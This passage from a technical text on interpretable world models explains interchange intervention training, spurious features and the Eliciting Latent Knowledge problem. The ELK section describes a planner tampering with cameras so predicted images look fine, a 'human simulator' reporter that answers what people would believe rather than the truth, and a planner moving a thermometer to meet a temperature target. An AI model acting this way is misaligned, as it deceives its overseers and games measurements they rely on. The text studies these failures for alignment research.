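Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced such a method, interchange intervention training. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces one latent of the base with the same latent from the source. It then trains the output to match what would happen if the named variable really had the source's value and everything else stayed as in the base. In the notation used here, with tildes for the source, f for the true dynamics and g for the process that turns states into observations, the loss is

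L_swap = ‖D(F(z with zᵢ := z̃ᵢ, a)) − g(f(s with sᵢ := s̃ᵢ, a))‖²

In the three-latent model, a base state of (3, 1) gives the latents (3, 1, 3). Swapping in the first latent from a source state of (2, 4) changes them to (2, 1, 3). The predictor forecasts the first feature from the third latent, which is still 3, so it outputs (2.7, 0.5) instead of (1.8, 0.5), and L_swap is 0.81. A predictor that averaged the first and third latents would forecast 2.25 for the first feature, for a loss of about 0.20. The loss reaches zero only when the forecast of the first feature depends on the first latent alone.

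Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss over all pairs makes the network follow the causal structure of the named variables under such swaps. They tested the method on images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images never showed certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but the test images did. Percentages on the test images were:

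| Training | Correct answers | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Answers and digit labels | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Recombined images | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps within the same place only | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| Swaps within and between places | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Swaps and digit labels | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Digit labels correspond to a feature loss with trained probes, and here they had no effect on their own. Swapping latents also failed unless it moved them between grid positions, which gave the network the information that every position holds the same kind of thing. Much of the gain came from that information. Cutting up and recombining the images worked almost as well.

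The two methods differ more clearly in an experiment where a language model had to label the logical relation between two sentences. After training on recombined sentences, the model answered perfectly but often responded wrongly to swaps. Interchange training brought accuracy on both the task and the swaps close to 100 per cent when it targeted layer six or later of the model's twelve layers.

The method requires the correct outcome of every swap. A simulator can compute it, and so can known equations with a way to render the result, but ordinary recordings don't contain it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies interchange training to blood glucose forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes, using a causal diagram of the variables. A world model like PIWM doesn't need this training because its equations take only the named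 latents as input and have no second copy to use.

Even a model that passes the swap test may compute part of a named variable outside the component assigned to it. *InterpBench* (2024) also swaps the components that correspond to no named variable and trains the model so that these swaps don't change its output. In a world model, the residual latents have to affect the output, so a designer could only require that swapping them not change the forecast of the named feature. That requirement would be wrong whenever an unnamed condition, such as ice on the road, affects the named feature.

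*PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy under swaps supports the correspondence for the pairs tested but doesn't prove an exact match. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that this accuracy score compares only outputs, so it doesn't test the intermediate steps. The paper also uses only linear maps between latents and named variables, because a successful match is weaker evidence when the map can be nonlinear.

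### Features that separate only after training

Suppose a camera films a ball under a fixed lamp, so that the ball's shadow always falls 0.5 metres to its right. An encoder that outputs the shadow's position minus 0.5 then has zero feature loss. Training may even favour this encoder if the shadow covers more pixels than the ball. If someone moves the lamp so that the shadow falls 0.5 metres to the left, the latent is wrong by a metre. Swapping latents during training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error is in the encoder and the forecast may use the latent correctly.

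The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to cause this. Suppose two features have zero mean, unit variance and a correlation of 0.99 in the training data. An encoder that makes the best linear prediction of the intended feature from the other one has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. If the features become independent after training, its error rises to 1 + 0.99² ≈ 1.98, which is about a hundred times as large and twice the error of always guessing the average.

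Only cases where the features differ can separate them. The engineer can move the lamp during data collection, vary its position in a simulator, or erase the shadow from some images and keep the ball's label. To separate the resistor's temperature from its resistance, the engineer has to swap the resistor. A few such cases may be enough for a simple encoder, but the digit experiment suggests that a deep network may need more. The network in that experiment had labels for every digit and still failed when familiar digits appeared in new places.

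Planning with the world model can also break a correlation that held in the recordings. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and these may differ from the recorded actions. The resulting errors can be severe. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a rule fits every recorded action but reverses the effect of others. Data from a planner that already uses the model is therefore especially informative, if someone labels it.

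### Labels that record what people or sensors report

A label for temperature is a thermometer reading. If a latent tracks the reading instead of the temperature, the feature loss will be zero even when the thermometer is wrong. As with the ball and its shadow, the latent tracks the wrong quantity, but here more labelled data doesn't help, because the labels record the reading whenever it differs from the temperature.

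*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem using a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to find actions that lead to good predicted images. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, so the images look fine whatever has really happened. The model may well represent the tampering in its latents, because it had to predict how the tampering would affect the images.

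To get at this information, the designer trains a reporter, a network that answers questions from the latents, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People supply the training answers after looking at the images. Let s be the truth, 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if not, and let h(x) be the answer a person gives after seeing image x. Two quite different reporters can fit the data:

direct translator: R(z) = s

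human simulator: R(z) = h(D(z))

The direct translator reads from the latents whether the diamond is there. The human simulator decodes the image and predicts what a person would say about it. If people answer every training question correctly, h(x) always equals s and both reporters have zero loss. If a thief later puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator answers 0 and the simulator answers 1.

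Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they give the simulator a lower loss than the translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and a photograph fools them in 10. The translator's answers differ from those 10 labels, so its average squared error is 0.01, while the simulator's is still zero.

A designer might add a preference for simple or fast reporters, hoping that translating the model's latents is easier than imitating a person. But if the latents are hard to translate and people judge images by simple rules, this preference selects the reporter that imitates a person.

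Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more. If an image leaves a question open, a simulator of an uncertain person may give the same answer for many different latent states, whereas a translator's answer changes with the state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the latents as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the image, then answers as if it were true. Its answers vary as much as a translator's but aren't reliable.

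Better measurements help. For example, an engineer can cover the thermometer, measure the temperature with a second one, and use the second reading as the label. This penalises a latent that tracks only the first thermometer. But it covers only the faults the engineer thought of, and a latent that tracks the engineer's conclusion from both thermometers, rather than the temperature itself, would still fit all the labels.

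A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* objects to inferring too much from the loss, because what a network learns depends not only on imperfect grading but also on which internal computations training strengthens. This point is fair and matches the earlier finding that training can favour some solutions over others with the same loss. But it gives no reason to expect training to produce the translator, so a designer would still need evidence about which reporter training produced.

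The worry that a latent may track a measurement rather than the quantity being measured is smaller for positions and temperatures than for human welfare, because engineers can check instruments against one another. It grows when a planner optimises the prediction. If a temperature latent tracks the thermometer's reading, a planner that has to keep the latent below 72 degrees can succeed by moving the thermometer away from the heat.

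### Variables that have no name

All these remedies assume that someone can list the features that matter. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of its work on latent knowledge, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Some variables in the AI's model have no counterpart in the person's.

Chen and colleagues filmed a lava lamp, and people could not recognise the variables that their program found in it. Suppose a designer names only the height and width of the largest blob. Two recordings can have the same values for both and still show different movements a second later, so a model restricted to those values cannot forecast both recordings correctly.

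If the two named latents are the only ones, training can lower the loss by encoding the missing variable in their fine variations, as it did with the traffic light. Strict rounding would prevent most of this but make the forecast worse. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifiers show how much accuracy can be lost. With only 22 concepts, a classifier that kept leakage to a minimum identified 48 per cent of the birds, compared with 73 per cent for the one with 500 residual latents, although the two recognised the concepts about equally well.

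Researchers disagree about what to do when the list of features is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes that information in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread. They conclude that if nobody can label the missing features, the data doesn't suit this kind of model. Espinosa Zarlenga considers that impractical because real lists are almost always incomplete. He would accept extra information as long as it stays separate from the part of the representation that people edit.

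For world models, Espinosa Zarlenga's position seems more workable, since a camera image always contains more than anyone can list. But Parisini and colleagues' warning still applies to the residual latents. They cite classifiers that represent each concept by a whole vector and that stayed about as accurate after researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the named concepts. A model with that much room for other information can perform well while the named features contribute very little.

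A designer can at least detect that a variable is missing by swapping the residual latents of two recordings in which all the named features match. If the swap makes the forecast of a named feature less accurate, the residuals contain something that affects that feature. In the lava lamp, this would show that height and width are not enough to predict the blob's next height, but it would not show what the missing variable is or whether people would have a word for it.
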